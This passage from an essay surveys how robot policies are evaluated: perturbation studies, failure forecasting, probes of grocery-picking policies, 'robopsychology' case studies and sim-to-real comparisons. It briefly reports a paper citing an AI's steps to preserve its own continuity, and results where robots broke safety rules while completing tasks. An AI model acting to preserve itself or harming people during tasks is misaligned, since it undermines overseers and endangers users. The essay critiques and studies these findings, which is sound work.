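| Physical tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Most of the reduction in trials came from stopping early and giving partial credit, not from how N-SCORE chooses its stakes. An older betting method with the same partial credit needed 604 simulated trials and only 260 physical ones. N-SCORE did better on harder comparisons. In a comparison of four policies with continuous scores, it needed 1,419 trials, while the older method used 1,881 and still could not separate two of the policies.

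Giving partial credit changes what is measured as well as the number of trials. One of the pancake policies picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 of its trials, but served it in only four. It would earn a respectable partial score, which is useful to a researcher deciding what to fix but much less useful to someone who wants the pancake served. Researchers also can't tell where either of two policies will fail just from finding that one has the higher average score.

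### Changing one thing at a time

Experimenters vary a robot's conditions to learn where its policy fails, but the number of possible tests grows very quickly with the number of conditions. Suppose ten conditions matter, such as lighting, table height and the wording of the instruction, and each has five settings. That gives 5<sup>10</sup> = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing each one once, at a minute a trial, would take over 18 years without a break, and a single trial would still reveal little about how a robot that behaves partly at random performs under that combination.

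Changing one condition at a time from a standard arrangement requires only 41 set-ups, and running 20 trials of each takes less than 14 hours. Nearly all perturbation studies limit the number of set-ups this way.

In *Colosseum V2*, Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) carried out a large study of this kind in simulation. They defined 28 tasks for one or two robot arms, from lifting a cube to threading, and 19 perturbations of the robot's visual input, its instructions, and the size and position of the objects. They ran 200 trials for each pairing of a task and a perturbation. The two policies were π<sub>0.5</sub>, which Higham and colleagues also tested, and ACT, a much smaller policy that learned only from demonstrations of these tasks. Both had 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task.

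Changes in appearance, such as new colours, textures or camera positions, lowered ACT's success rate by about 29 per cent on average with either one arm or two, and π<sub>0.5</sub>'s by 8 per cent with one arm and 10 per cent with two. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π<sub>0.5</sub> benefited from a larger vision component and from earlier training on images from the web. But ACT did better when nothing had changed, with average success rates of 29.2 per cent (one arm) and 44.5 per cent (two arms), against 21.2 and 12.6 per cent for π<sub>0.5</sub>. Someone who used these standard-task results to predict which policy was less sensitive to appearance would have wrongly chosen ACT.

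The language tests are the most instructive. Morgan and colleagues reworded the instruction, removed it, replaced it with random English words, or replaced it with the instruction for a different task. None of these changes made much difference to ACT, which apparently went on doing the original task even when told to do another. The last three tests make it much more likely that ACT ignores the instruction altogether, as Morgan and colleagues suspect. If they had tried only the rewording, which lowered ACT's success rate by less than 1 per cent, ACT might have seemed to understand every paraphrase.

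The two-armed π<sub>0.5</sub> did respond to language:

| Change to the instruction | Relative fall in π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success rate, two arms |
|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 63.6% |
| No instruction | 72.2% |
| Instruction for a different task | 87.8% |
| Random English words | 91.2% |

Paraphrasing the instruction lowered performance almost as much as removing it, so this policy seems to depend more on the exact wording than on the meaning. The third row is ambiguous, because a robot that obeyed the substituted instruction would also have failed the original task. A record of what the robot did instead would show how much of that drop came from following the substituted instruction.

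A larger banana was easier to scoop up, so not every perturbation makes a task harder. Of the physical changes, moving the objects to random starting positions did the most harm, cutting the success rates of both two-armed policies by 40 to 50 per cent. In a smaller set of trials with ACT on a physical arm, the relative effects differed from the simulated ones by 12.3 percentage points on average.

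### Do single changes predict the combination?

A robot in a kitchen can face dim light, a knocked camera and an oddly phrased request all at once. Testing each change separately is enough only if researchers can use the results to predict how the robot will behave when the changes are combined.

The simplest way to predict how often a robot will succeed under two changes at once is to multiply its success rates under each. If it succeeds in 75 per cent of trials in dim light and in 75 per cent with the camera knocked, the predicted rate with both is 56 per cent. This assumes that the two changes cause failures independently. If both cause failures in the same arrangements of objects, the robot can cope with either change alone in 75 per cent of arrangements. If they cause failures in entirely different arrangements, the figure is only 50 per cent. Even where the robot can cope with either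 change alone, it may fail when it faces both.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities. They tested six vision-language-action models in simulation under six kinds of change: to the camera's position, the lighting, the arm's starting position, the image quality, the accuracy of the robot's movements, and the wording of the instruction. From each of 400 starting arrangements across 40 tasks, they ran every model under each change separately, and then under all six at once with the same settings. They repeated this at three levels of severity, for a total of 8,400 trials per model.

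Failures tended to cluster in the same arrangements. If failures were independent, the share of arrangements in which a model succeeded under all six changes, each applied separately, would be about the product of its six success rates. For five of the models, the share was higher than that at every level of severity. The sixth model nearly always failed when the six changes were combined, so its results provide little evidence about combinations.

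The researchers then compared how models handled the six changes separately and all together. They called it an *emergent failure* when a model passed every separate test but failed the combined one, and a *compensated success* when it failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. The table gives both as percentages of the 400 arrangements.

| Model and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Outcomes that changed | Net effect |
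|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5 | 13.75 | 27.25 | +0.25 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5 | 12.5 | 29.0 | −4.0 |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, medium | 20.25 | 13.25 | 33.5 | −7.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75 | 11.75 | 34.5 | −11.0 |

In the first row, the number of arrangements that passed all six separate tests predicts OpenVLA-OFT's combined success rate almost exactly. But using the same results to predict which arrangements would fail gives the wrong answer for more than a quarter of them. For VLA-JEPA at the mild level, 13 per cent of arrangements failed the combined test, and three-quarters of those had passed every separate test.

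Some of these changed outcomes may be due to chance. A policy that succeeded at random in 95 per cent of trials under each separate change would pass all six tests 73.5 per cent of the time. If it also passed the combined test 73.5 per cent of the time, again at random, the two results would disagree in 39 per cent of arrangements, even though the arrangements did not differ. Three of the models, including π<sub>0.5</sub> and VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole experiment with those three and found that the rates of emergent failure and compensated success changed by less than three percentage points. These stable totals do not rule out chance, which would produce them too. A better check would be to count how often the same arrangement gave a different result when they repeated the same test.

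More than a quarter of outcomes also changed for OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA. Randomness in the policy is a less likely explanation for these two models because neither is among the three. For them, the separate tests do seem to be a poor guide to individual arrangements.

The separate tests predict average success unevenly. In 10 of the 18 pairings of model and severity level, the combined success rate differed from the share that passed the separate tests by more than chance would easily explain. Two of these differences were no longer clear when the researchers repeated the experiment. One of them, for π<sub>0.5</sub> at the medium level, shrank from −7 to −3 points.

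The experiment does not show which changes interact. Six changes, each present or absent, make 64 combinations, and Sawada and Kasahara tested eight of them, covering no changes, each change alone and all six together. An investigator who expects a dim kitchen and a knocked camera would do best to test that pair directly. In the example with ten conditions, testing every pair of changes would take another 720 set-ups, which is feasible but would still miss effects that need three changes at once.

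### An eleventh task for a humanoid

Even a complete account of the effects of lighting, cameras and wording would cover only the tasks tested. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice trials and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 trials, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

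If we don't know what an eleventh task would be, 61 per cent is a reasonable guess at Astra's chance of success, but its success rate varied enormously between tasks. Astra succeeded in all ten trials with the toy piano, all ten with the abacus, and all ten in which it had to fit a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Neither Astra nor any other model finished a trial with even one item of laundry in the washing machine. If Astra's chance of success had been 61 per cent at every task, the probability of it failing all ten laundry trials would have been about 1 in 12,000.

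The relevant sample for predicting an eleventh task is therefore ten tasks, not 100 trials. If all eleven were a random sample from the same large collection, the new task's result would have at least a 9 in 11 chance, or 82 per cent, of falling within the range of the first ten. That range runs from no successes to ten out of ten, so it includes every possible result. Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes random selection, and Artificial Analysis chose the tasks deliberately to represent household and light industrial work.

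Resemblance between tasks is more helpful. Astra seems more likely to succeed with a xylophone than with a duvet cover, because its piano and laundry trials suggest that it can hit small fixed targets but cannot handle cloth. However, each explanation is a guess from one task. The laundry trials might have failed because of the cloth or because of the reach into the drum. Dishes are rigid, yet loading them into a rack succeeded in only five of 90 trials across all the models. An experimenter could separate the explanations by asking the robot to handle a towel on an open shelf and a wooden block in the drum.

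The score also depends on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. A result for "GPT-6.2 Astra" describes Astra with a particular set of controls, five practice trials, and the notes it made from them.

A prediction about the best available robot may not hold for a particular robot. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) followed five robot benchmarks and found that the share of tasks the best policy completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Developers had released nine of the ten highest-ranked policies during those months, so most of the rise came from new policies. A robot bought in August and never updated would have been no better at laundry in November.

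### Forecasting failures before the test

A stricter test of understanding is to predict a policy's failures in new conditions before testing it there. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictive Red Teaming* for two policies that grasped objects on a table. Each policy succeeded in about 65 per cent of trials under normal conditions. The researchers chose twelve changes to these conditions, including coloured lights, coloured table covers, a person standing nearby and a different table height.

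Their method, RoboART, takes camera images from the start of normal trials and alters each one with an image-editing program, for example by adding a person. It then feeds the edited image to the policy and measures how far the policy's internal representation of it lies from those of familiar images. An image counts as abnormal if this distance exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 35 per cent of normal images counted as abnormal, to match the known failure rate. If 80 per cent of the edited images exceed the threshold, the forecast success rate is 20 per cent.

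To score the forecasts, they ran more than 500 physical trials, with at least 20 for each policy and change:

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between forecast and actual order of difficulty (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error in the forecast success rate | 10 points | 19 points |

RoboART correctly predicted that a slightly different table height would matter much more than somebody standing close by. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent, while the person made little difference. The opposite guess would have been plausible, because the training data contained objects in many positions.

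An average error of 19 points is still large for anyone who needs to know the actual success rate. Part of the error arises because 20 trials measure a success rate only roughly. RoboART also cannot predict the effect of changes that aren't visible, such as a heavier object that looks the same, and it examines only the first moment of a trial.

A forecaster can rank policies correctly and still get their success rates wrong. If it predicts rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent for three policies whose true rates are 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the ranking is perfect but every rate is 40 points too low. A buyer can choose a policy from the ranking alone, but needs accurate rates to estimate how many glasses the robot will break. Even accurate rates don't predict which glasses it will break or how.

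Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, made forecasts of all these kinds. They trained a video-generating model to show what a robot's cameras would see after each movement, so that a policy could act in a generated scene. People watched the resulting eight-second videos and marked each a success or a failure. The researchers compared these results with more than 1,600 trials on a physical two-armed robot.

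The videos ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. For the best version, they also predicted which changes to the scene would matter most. Extra toys on the table did the least harm, a new background did more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up did the most. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the four kinds of change tested can be ordered in only 24 ways.

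The videos also predicted specific behaviour. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy often reached for a more familiar object, such as a banana, which a success rate would have recorded only as a failure. In another video, the robot is told to grab a red block quickly while a person's hand is near the block, and the gripper touches the hand. In a third, the robot closes a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers set up the hand and laptop scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

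This comes closest to what a robopsychologist wants, a forecast, later confirmed by trial, of what the robot will do in a stated situation. But these are selected examples, so judging the method would also require knowing how many of the unsafe actions in the videos did not happen in reality, and how many real ones did not appear in the videos. The video model sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere, so false alarms are likely.

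Forecasting is easier once a trial has begun. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a system that raises an alarm when the robot's observations look unfamiliar and, at the same time, its planned actions become unusually varied. It caught 91 per cent of failures, but an alarm that always sounded would catch all of them, so false alarms must be measured too. *FIERCE* (2026) accounts for them by reporting the chance that a detector gives a higher warning score to a failed run than to a successful one. Guessing would score 0.5. On tasks that the detector had not seen in training, it scored 0.822 when given the whole run, but only 0.693 when given the first half, when there would still have been time to stop the robot.

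## Using partial knowledge of a robot's insides

RoboART's forecasts depended on partial knowledge of the policy's internals. Most investigators similarly know part of what is inside a robot, such as its wiring, its training data or the contents of its memory, but not enough to calculate what it will do.

The case of a robot arm facing a basket and six groceries shows what such partial knowledge adds. When told to put the ketchup in the basket, the arm does so. When then told to put the milk in the basket, it puts the ketchup in again, following every part of the instruction except the word "milk".

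Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, deliberately produced this fault in four learned policies. π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action models. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are *world-action models*, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The researchers used ten simulated scenes, each with six objects visible and within reach. They kept each scene the same and asked for the other five objects in turn, then repeated the test on physical robots with two of the policies.

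| | Went for the requested object | Went for the usual object | Completed the task with the usual object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, simulated | 13.0% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 1.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulated | 0.5% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulated | 1.8% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π<sub>0.5</sub>, physical | 10.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, physical | 4.2% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

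Every policy did worse than chance, since a robot picking one of the six objects at random would have chosen the requested one about 17 per cent of the time. With the original instructions, however, all four policies had succeeded in at least 98 per cent of simulated trials.

### Reasoning from the design

Someone who knew only how these policies learned could have foreseen the danger. Many robot datasets pair each scene with a single task. Let *s* be the scene and *g* the object the instruction names. If *g* = *h*(*s*) in every demonstration, then the rules "take *g*" and "take *h*(*s*)" produce the same movements throughout the training data. Training that rewards only a match with the demonstrations therefore rewards both rules equally. As with Moore's machines, no amount of testing on familiar pairs would distinguish the two rules, but here a single unfamiliar request can.

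The training data doesn't settle which rule a policy has learned, but it does suggest where the fault should be mildest. If the same scene comes with several different tasks, a policy has to use the words to succeed at all. Jiang and colleagues have results that bear on this. They replaced whole instructions with random sentences of the type "Find the rusty whale and bring it to the volcano", and counted how often each policy still completed the original task:

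| Success rate with a random sentence | π<sub>0.5</sub> | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery tasks (each scene has its own target) | 64.9% | 52.8% | 87.0% | 49.2% |
| "Goal" tasks (same objects, different things to do) | 11.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 12.0% |

All four policies depended far more on the instruction when the scene alone was not enough to identify the task. The two groups of tasks also differ in other ways, but the prediction held when it could easily have failed.

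In a milder test, random nouns replaced only the names of objects, and π<sub>0.5</sub> still completed 96.6 per cent of the grocery tasks. This result is weak evidence about whether the policy needs the target's name, because that name probably remained in about half of these tasks. The researchers' list of 45 replaceable words includes "basket" and "butter" but not "milk", "ketchup", "soup", "juice" or "dressing".

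### Robots with beliefs and plans

An engineer can also describe a robot's design in terms of what the robot believes and wants. In *Experimental Robot Psychology* (1985), Kurt Konolige of the research institute SRI International recommended this for robots that plan together in open-ended surroundings, where each has to reason about the others. He wanted designers to take seriously the idea that a robot's internal state expresses beliefs about the world, desires to change it, and intentions, which are plans likely to bring the change about. His method was to formalise the design of an existing robot and infer its beliefs and plans from that description. Despite the word "experimental" in the paper's title, he worked from design to behaviour, as Susan Calvin was trained to do.

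Suppose a robot's memory contains the entries "the milk is on shelf 2" and "goal: milk in basket", and its program turns such a pair into a plan to visit the shelf. Anyone who knows the entries and the program can deduce that the robot will go to shelf 2, even if somebody has since moved the milk to the fridge. Describing the entry about the milk's location as a belief is useful because it helps people predict this mistake.

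*Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) describes a mobile robot of this kind, also at SRI, whose beliefs, desires and intentions were explicit entries that its program could manipulate. If such a robot fetched ketchup instead of milk, an engineer could look up the reason. The goal entry might name ketchup, which would mean that the robot had misheard. If the goal entry correctly named milk, the recorded position of the milk might be wrong. If both entries were right, the engineer would check the plan or the gripper.

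### The intentional stance

People can predict a learned policy's behaviour as if it had a goal, even though it has no entry labelled "goal". The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act to satisfy those wants. Dennett contrasted this with the *design stance*, which predicts from what a thing was built to do, and the *physical stance*, which predicts from physics. *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots* points out that researchers often confuse the intentional stance with folk psychology, people's everyday ideas about minds, and with theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others. Since the stance is a strategy for prediction, researchers can judge it by how often its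 predictions are correct.

People would naturally assume that the grocery robot can recognise the objects and wants to do what it is told. This assumption correctly predicts the outcome in at least 98 per cent of the ordinary simulated trials, but it predicts the robot's choice in at most 13 per cent of trials when the instruction names a different object.

Attributing different beliefs or desires to the robot does little to rescue the stance. If the robot mistakes the ketchup for milk, its mistaken belief would have to change with every request, because it also tends to take the ketchup when asked for barbecue sauce or cream cheese. A desire for ketchup doesn't fit the results either. Ketchup is in six of the ten scenes but is the usual target in only one, and in the others the policies nearly always take that scene's own usual object. "It wants to do what it always does here" fits the results,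 but it only restates the rule "take *h*(*s*)" and suggests behaviour that nobody has tested, for instance that the robot would search for the ketchup if someone hid it.

Treating a robot as having a goal predicts its behaviour well when the robot finds another way to the same end if something blocks it, and pursues a different end if its instruction changes. The shirt-folding robot met the first condition when it picked up two shirts, separated them and folded one. The stance misleads when behaviour depends on something irrelevant to the supposed goal, such as which groceries are next to each other. An investigator can easily check for this by keeping the scene fixed and changing the instruction.

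### Looking inside the learned policies

One explanation for the fault is that the word "milk" gets lost somewhere inside the policy. To test this, Jiang and colleagues used *linear probes*, which are simple formulas for recovering a fact from a network's internal activity. They recorded the activity associated with the instruction's words in π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T N1.7, for all 60 combinations of a simulated scene and a named object. They then fitted a weighted sum of the recorded values for each possible object, so that the named object would score highest. The probes identified the named object almost perfectly on combinations held out from the fitting.

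The probes' success rules out a complete loss of the word, but it is unsurprising. The instructions differed only in the name of the object, and the probes examined the part of the network that receives that name. A probe can succeed there even if the policy never connects the word "milk" with the carton on the table.

The researchers also examined whether the change of wording affects the movements that the policies compute. All four policies produce an action by starting from random numbers and refining them in several passes through a network of many layers. π<sub>0.5</sub> makes ten passes through 18 layers. Normally only the result of the last layer in each pass counts. The researchers applied the policy's own output formula after every layer, which gave them 180 rough drafts of each planned movement. They call this an *action lens*. For every draft they calculated

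*D* = (1/*d*) Σ (*a*<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>2</sup>,

where *a*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are the *d* numbers describing the movement under the changed and original instructions. The camera images and the random starting numbers were the same for both.

In all four policies, naming an object that was not in the scene generally changed the drafts least, naming another visible object changed them more, and a random sentence changed them most. The differences mostly grew in the later passes. So the instruction affects how the policies compute movement. But *D* measures only the size of a change. If the original draft moves the hand 5 units to the right, drafts that move it 4 and 6 units give the same *D*, although only one of them may bring it closer to the milk. The results also come from one successful run per policy, and the robot never carried out the altered movements.

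The researchers also measured *attention*, the mechanism by which one part of the network draws on information from other parts. They estimated what share of the information reaching π<sub>0.5</sub>'s movement-producing part came from the instruction. It was 26 to 28 per cent in the one-armed simulated tasks, about 10 per cent on the physical robot, and under 2 per cent in a set of two-armed simulated tasks. They take the low shares as a sign that language contributes weakly, but their success rates show that a small share can evidently still matter a good deal. Random sentences cut π<sub>0.5</sub>'s success rate by about a third in both the grocery tasks and the two-armed tasks, although the instruction's share was less than a tenth as large in the two-armed tasks.

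Before its final training on these tasks, π<sub>0.5</sub>'s internal activity for the same named object was similar across scenes. Afterwards, in the middle layers, activity for different objects in the same scene was more alike. A second analysis showed the same shift in both π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T N1.7. This is what one would expect if the policies had learned "take *h*(*s*)" from data in which the correct object could be identified from the scene alone, though it does not prove that the change in internal activity caused the fault.

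### Information that does not control behaviour

A made-up policy shows how all these findings can be true together. Suppose the robot aims its hand at the point

0.9 × (position of the usual object) + 0.1 × (position of the named object).

Both positions are present inside the robot, so a probe could recover either one. Changing the named object changes the planned movement, so the action lens would show a difference. But if the ketchup and the milk are 30 centimetres apart, the hand goes to a point only 3 centimetres from the centre of the ketchup, and the robot takes the ketchup, perhaps clumsily. π<sub>0.5</sub> did become clumsier in simulation. When it went for the usual object after a changed instruction, it completed the task about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent under the original instruction. Nobody has shown that the real policies combine positions in this way.

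To show that a piece of internal information controls behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes too. For example, they might replace the activity for "ketchup" with the activity for "milk" halfway through the network. Jiang and colleagues did not do this and claim no causal mechanism, but they describe two other studies from 2026 that did. Grant, Zhao and Wang inserted activity from one run into another and found that π<sub>0.5</sub> was only weakly sensitive to instructions that a probe could recover. VLA-Trace blocked chosen attention links and found that the routes by which information controls movement vary between models.

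None of the internal measurements predicted which object the robot would take better than the rule that it takes the usual one, which was right in 81 to 98 per cent of trials. But the measurements do help with choosing a repair. Together with the training data, they suggest adding demonstrations in which the same scene calls for different objects. Without them, a developer who thought the policy was losing the word might try a better language component instead.

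### Starting with behaviour

People found the fault by changing a word and watching the arm. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on interpretability at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the 2022 essay that called for black-box investigators of language models, partly because of his own experience examining the insides of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model. He found this much easier when he already knew which behaviours needed explaining, and somebody who had spent a long time with the model could point out those behaviours.

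He suggested writing with the models to learn their quirks, and running small experiments, such as comparing how models of different sizes continued "Grass is green, egg yolk is". Investigators could alter a text piece by piece to find where a model made sense of the text and where it relied on a proxy, a clue that usually goes with the right answer. They could also look for text that seemed natural but made the model do something very strange. He thought the work would suit people who loved language but not mathematics, and offered to pay some of them to try it for a few months. The models have changed greatly since then, but the scene the grocery robot relied on is the kind of proxy he had in mind.

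*Studying The Alien Mind*, a later essay co-written by Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, developed a similar idea called "LLM psychology" (an LLM is a large language model). It calls for both controlled experiments and field study, like Jane Goodall's years among chimpanzees, because experimenters test only what somebody has already thought of. An investigator studying a language model can switch from observation to experiment within minutes. If a chatbot unexpectedly gives advice that its developers trained it not to give, the investigator can return to the same point in the conversation, make the request sound less urgent, and see whether the chatbot still gives the advice.

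The essay also warns against tests designed around humans. The primatologist Frans de Waal says scientists once thought other primates were poor at recognising faces because they had tested them mostly on human faces. The primates turned out to be excellent at recognising faces of their own species. The essay makes a similar objection to a study that asked a language model whether it would say various political and religious statements, as if the model had a single stable personality. *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, an invited talk at NeurIPS 2025, recommended borrowing experimental methods from research on babies and animals, whose minds researchers also cannot assume are like their own.

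Investigators can only partly return a robot to an earlier point in a run. For the action lens, the researchers did this by recording each moment of a run and recalculating the movement with other instructions. A simulator can also restore the whole scene, but in a real kitchen an investigator can restore it only approximately.

The warning about human-centred tests applies here. Many depth cameras cannot measure the distance to clear glass, so if a robot repeatedly fails to pick up a drinking glass, the investigator should check what the sensors recorded before concluding that the robot does not know what a glass is.

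### Reading human traits into a machine

Even careful researchers find it hard to avoid human comparisons. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) notes that they say a model "hallucinates" when it states a falsehood or is "confused" when its answers conflict. The paper accepts that such words can make difficult ideas easier to grasp, but says the habit is largely automatic, so many people don't notice it. People also compare robots to humans. In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, people saw photographs of the humanoid iCub in everyday scenes and rated mechanical and mental explanations of what it did. They leaned toward the mechanical ones but also chose many mental ones. The study didn't test whether their explanations were correct.

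*Toward Robopsychology* (2025) shows what can go wrong. In it, Randolph and Randolph call for a scientific field under the name Asimov coined. Their evidence is a two-month case study of one collaboration with Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was both the subject of the study and a co-author. They report spontaneous creative work, unprompted expressions of emotion, and ways of communicating specific to the relationship, all of which they say went beyond the system's programming. They also report measurably better and more complex output when they treated the AI as a partner rather than a tool, which they call "dignity-based interaction".

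The case study can show that Claude produced certain text during one long collaboration. The abstract describes no comparison condition, and without one the study cannot show that dignity affected the text. Respectful users may also write longer requests, give more background and ask for more revisions, any of which could improve the output. A controlled test would give the same version of the model the same tasks in fresh conversations, using respectful and curt requests that contained the same information. People who did not know which kind of request had produced each result would score the results.

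The study also cannot show that the emotional language came from anything like emotion. A model that has learned from human writing may well produce such language whenever a conversation becomes intimate, whoever the other person is. Showing that the communication was specific to this relationship would require comparing it with other people's conversations with Claude. A surprising poem does not show that Claude exceeded its "programmed parameters", because its developers did not write a list of permitted behaviours. Claude's contribution as co-author cannot settle these matters, because its account of itself is more output from the system under study, produced under the influence of the same collaborator.

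*Paper VI* (2026), a later paper in the same series, declares the AI a living creature after two months of observation and blind testing. It lists the AI's steps to preserve its own continuity as evidence of a survival instinct. Blind testing can keep a scorer's expectations from affecting the count of such behaviours, but it cannot show whether they come from an instinct or from imitating the many stories in which a machine resists being switched off.

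Other people's reports make the relationship look less special. Riddick (2025) described working with ChatGPT for more than 500 days and about two million words, after which the system announced that it had developed new capabilities. The forum LessWrong rejected the report, explaining that such case studies are "almost always very similar" and usually less novel than their authors believe. If many users independently get such announcements, the cause is more likely to be something that the models or the long conversations have in common. In *Apparent Introspection in Claude*, a psychotherapist describes a year of philosophical and psychoanalytic conversations with the same model family that Randolph and Randolph studied, and concludes that humans easily project a mind onto fluent language. This reading is more cautious, but unstructured conversations cannot establish it either.

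Refusing all human comparisons would be a mistake as well. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* recounts how late nineteenth-century researchers freely attributed human qualities to animals, and how their successors, afraid of repeating this, denied animals the complex minds that later research found. A human comparison can suggest good hypotheses if it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong. Someone who calls the grocery robot "stubborn about ketchup" can put the ketchup in a scene where butter is the usual target, ask for the ketchup, and see which one the robot takes.

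## Whether findings carry over to other robots, places and times

An investigator who moves the ketchup into the butter scene and watches the arm learns about one policy on one robot, in one room, during one week. The owner of another robot of the same model will want to know whether it behaves the same way. Many of the trials described so far took place in simulators, so their results must also carry over to physical robots before they can help people who use a robot in their kitchen.

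### From simulation to reality

A simulator has to calculate how objects move and what the robot's cameras would show. Movement is hardest to calculate accurately where objects touch. If a gripper presses on a 300-gram glass from two sides with a force of 4 newtons each, friction can support a weight of up to 2 × 4 × μ newtons, where μ measures how well the surfaces grip each other. The glass weighs 2.9 newtons, so it slips out if μ is below about 0.37. If the simulator's designer sets μ at 0.5 but the real glass is wet and has a μ of 0.2, a grip that always works in simulation will always fail on the real glass.

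Simulators can also get images wrong. A simulator may leave out the reflection of a window in a steel tap, and a policy that takes pixels as input can respond to its absence. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* points out that simulated images still do not match those from real cameras, and that rebuilding a real scene photorealistically can take more than an hour. Small errors also accumulate in a closed loop. If the simulated hand stops half a centimetre short, the next camera image will be slightly wrong, and the next action may be as well.

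The roboticist Eric Jang once opposed simulation and spent three years on a project that avoided it, partly because real rooms get messy by themselves, while in a simulator somebody has to create the mess. Modelling a Rubik's cube that twisted properly could take weeks, while anyone could buy a real one. In 2021 he wrote that the project's success had changed his mind, because a robot that can do hundreds of things needs hundreds of tests. At a success rate of 50 per cent, even 5,000 trials leave an uncertainty of more than a percentage point either way. Testing a robot's cooking only on banana bread would not reveal that a change had improved the banana bread but spoiled the stir-fry. Jang predicted that people would specialise in using cheaper tests to guess the results of expensive physical ones.

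### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

To check such guesses, researchers run the same policies in a simulator and on a physical robot. Suppose three policies get these results:

| Policy | Success rate in reality | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% |
| B | 60% | 55% |
| C | 65% | 50% |

The simulator has put B and C in the wrong order, and all its success rates are too low. Yet Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the two columns follow a straight line, is 0.93. *SimFoundry* (2026) warns that this figure does not directly measure whether the ranking is right. Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks, and here it is 0.5. That is harsh on a simulator that confused two policies only 5 points apart, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation.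 If *R*<sub>i</sub> is the real success rate of policy *i*, and there are *n* policies, it is

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> max<sub>j</sub> |*R*<sub>i</sub> − *R*<sub>j</sub>|,

where the maximum covers only those policies *j* that the simulator places on the wrong side of policy *i*. For the table it is (0 + 5 + 5)/3, or 3.3 points, a mild error.

None of these measures would show that the simulator is too pessimistic. To detect this, *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on a surgical robot, uses the mean bias error, which is the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate. In the table, this error is −10 points.

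Recent simulators rank policies well, and some also predict success rates closely. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates across three tasks, with most simulated rates near the real ones. The comparison mixed easier and harder conditions, though, and a simulator can reach a high correlation largely by separating the two. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four policies from 20 matching starting arrangements in each of four tasks, and the simulated scores were slightly too high. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, they were too low, so no single correction would work for every simulator.

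*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest agreement between simulated and real results. Over 90 matched sessions, its learned simulator's predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of only 2.41 percentage points. The simulator's only ranking error was to predict a tie between two policies whose real totals differed by one success. The average difference is smaller than the error expected from the physical trials themselves, because with 90 trials per policy, the measured success rate of a policy that truly succeeds half the time will be off by about 4 points on average. Either the matching removed much of the chance variation or the close agreement was partly luck.

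Comparing a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the real world is laborious, because somebody has to recreate each scene in a real room, down to the textures and camera positions. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) did this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both settings, and a third failed in both by reaching for the carrot and not managing to grasp it. Three policies are too few to establish much, but a robopsychologist would value the agreement in how the third policy failed more than a matching score.

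A simulator can match a real robot's success rate without matching other aspects of its behaviour. In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave policies 200 simulated household tasks, each with a safety rule that the robot could break while completing the task, for example by spilling or tipping something. In between 6 and 21 per cent of successful trials, the robot broke the rule. A physical arm also broke safety rules in tests, but the simulated and real results agreed only in part. The researchers concluded that a simulator gives useful but imperfect warning of real safety problems. The mismatch may be partly because spills and bumps depend heavily on contact, but the researchers had also matched the simulated and real scenes only approximately.

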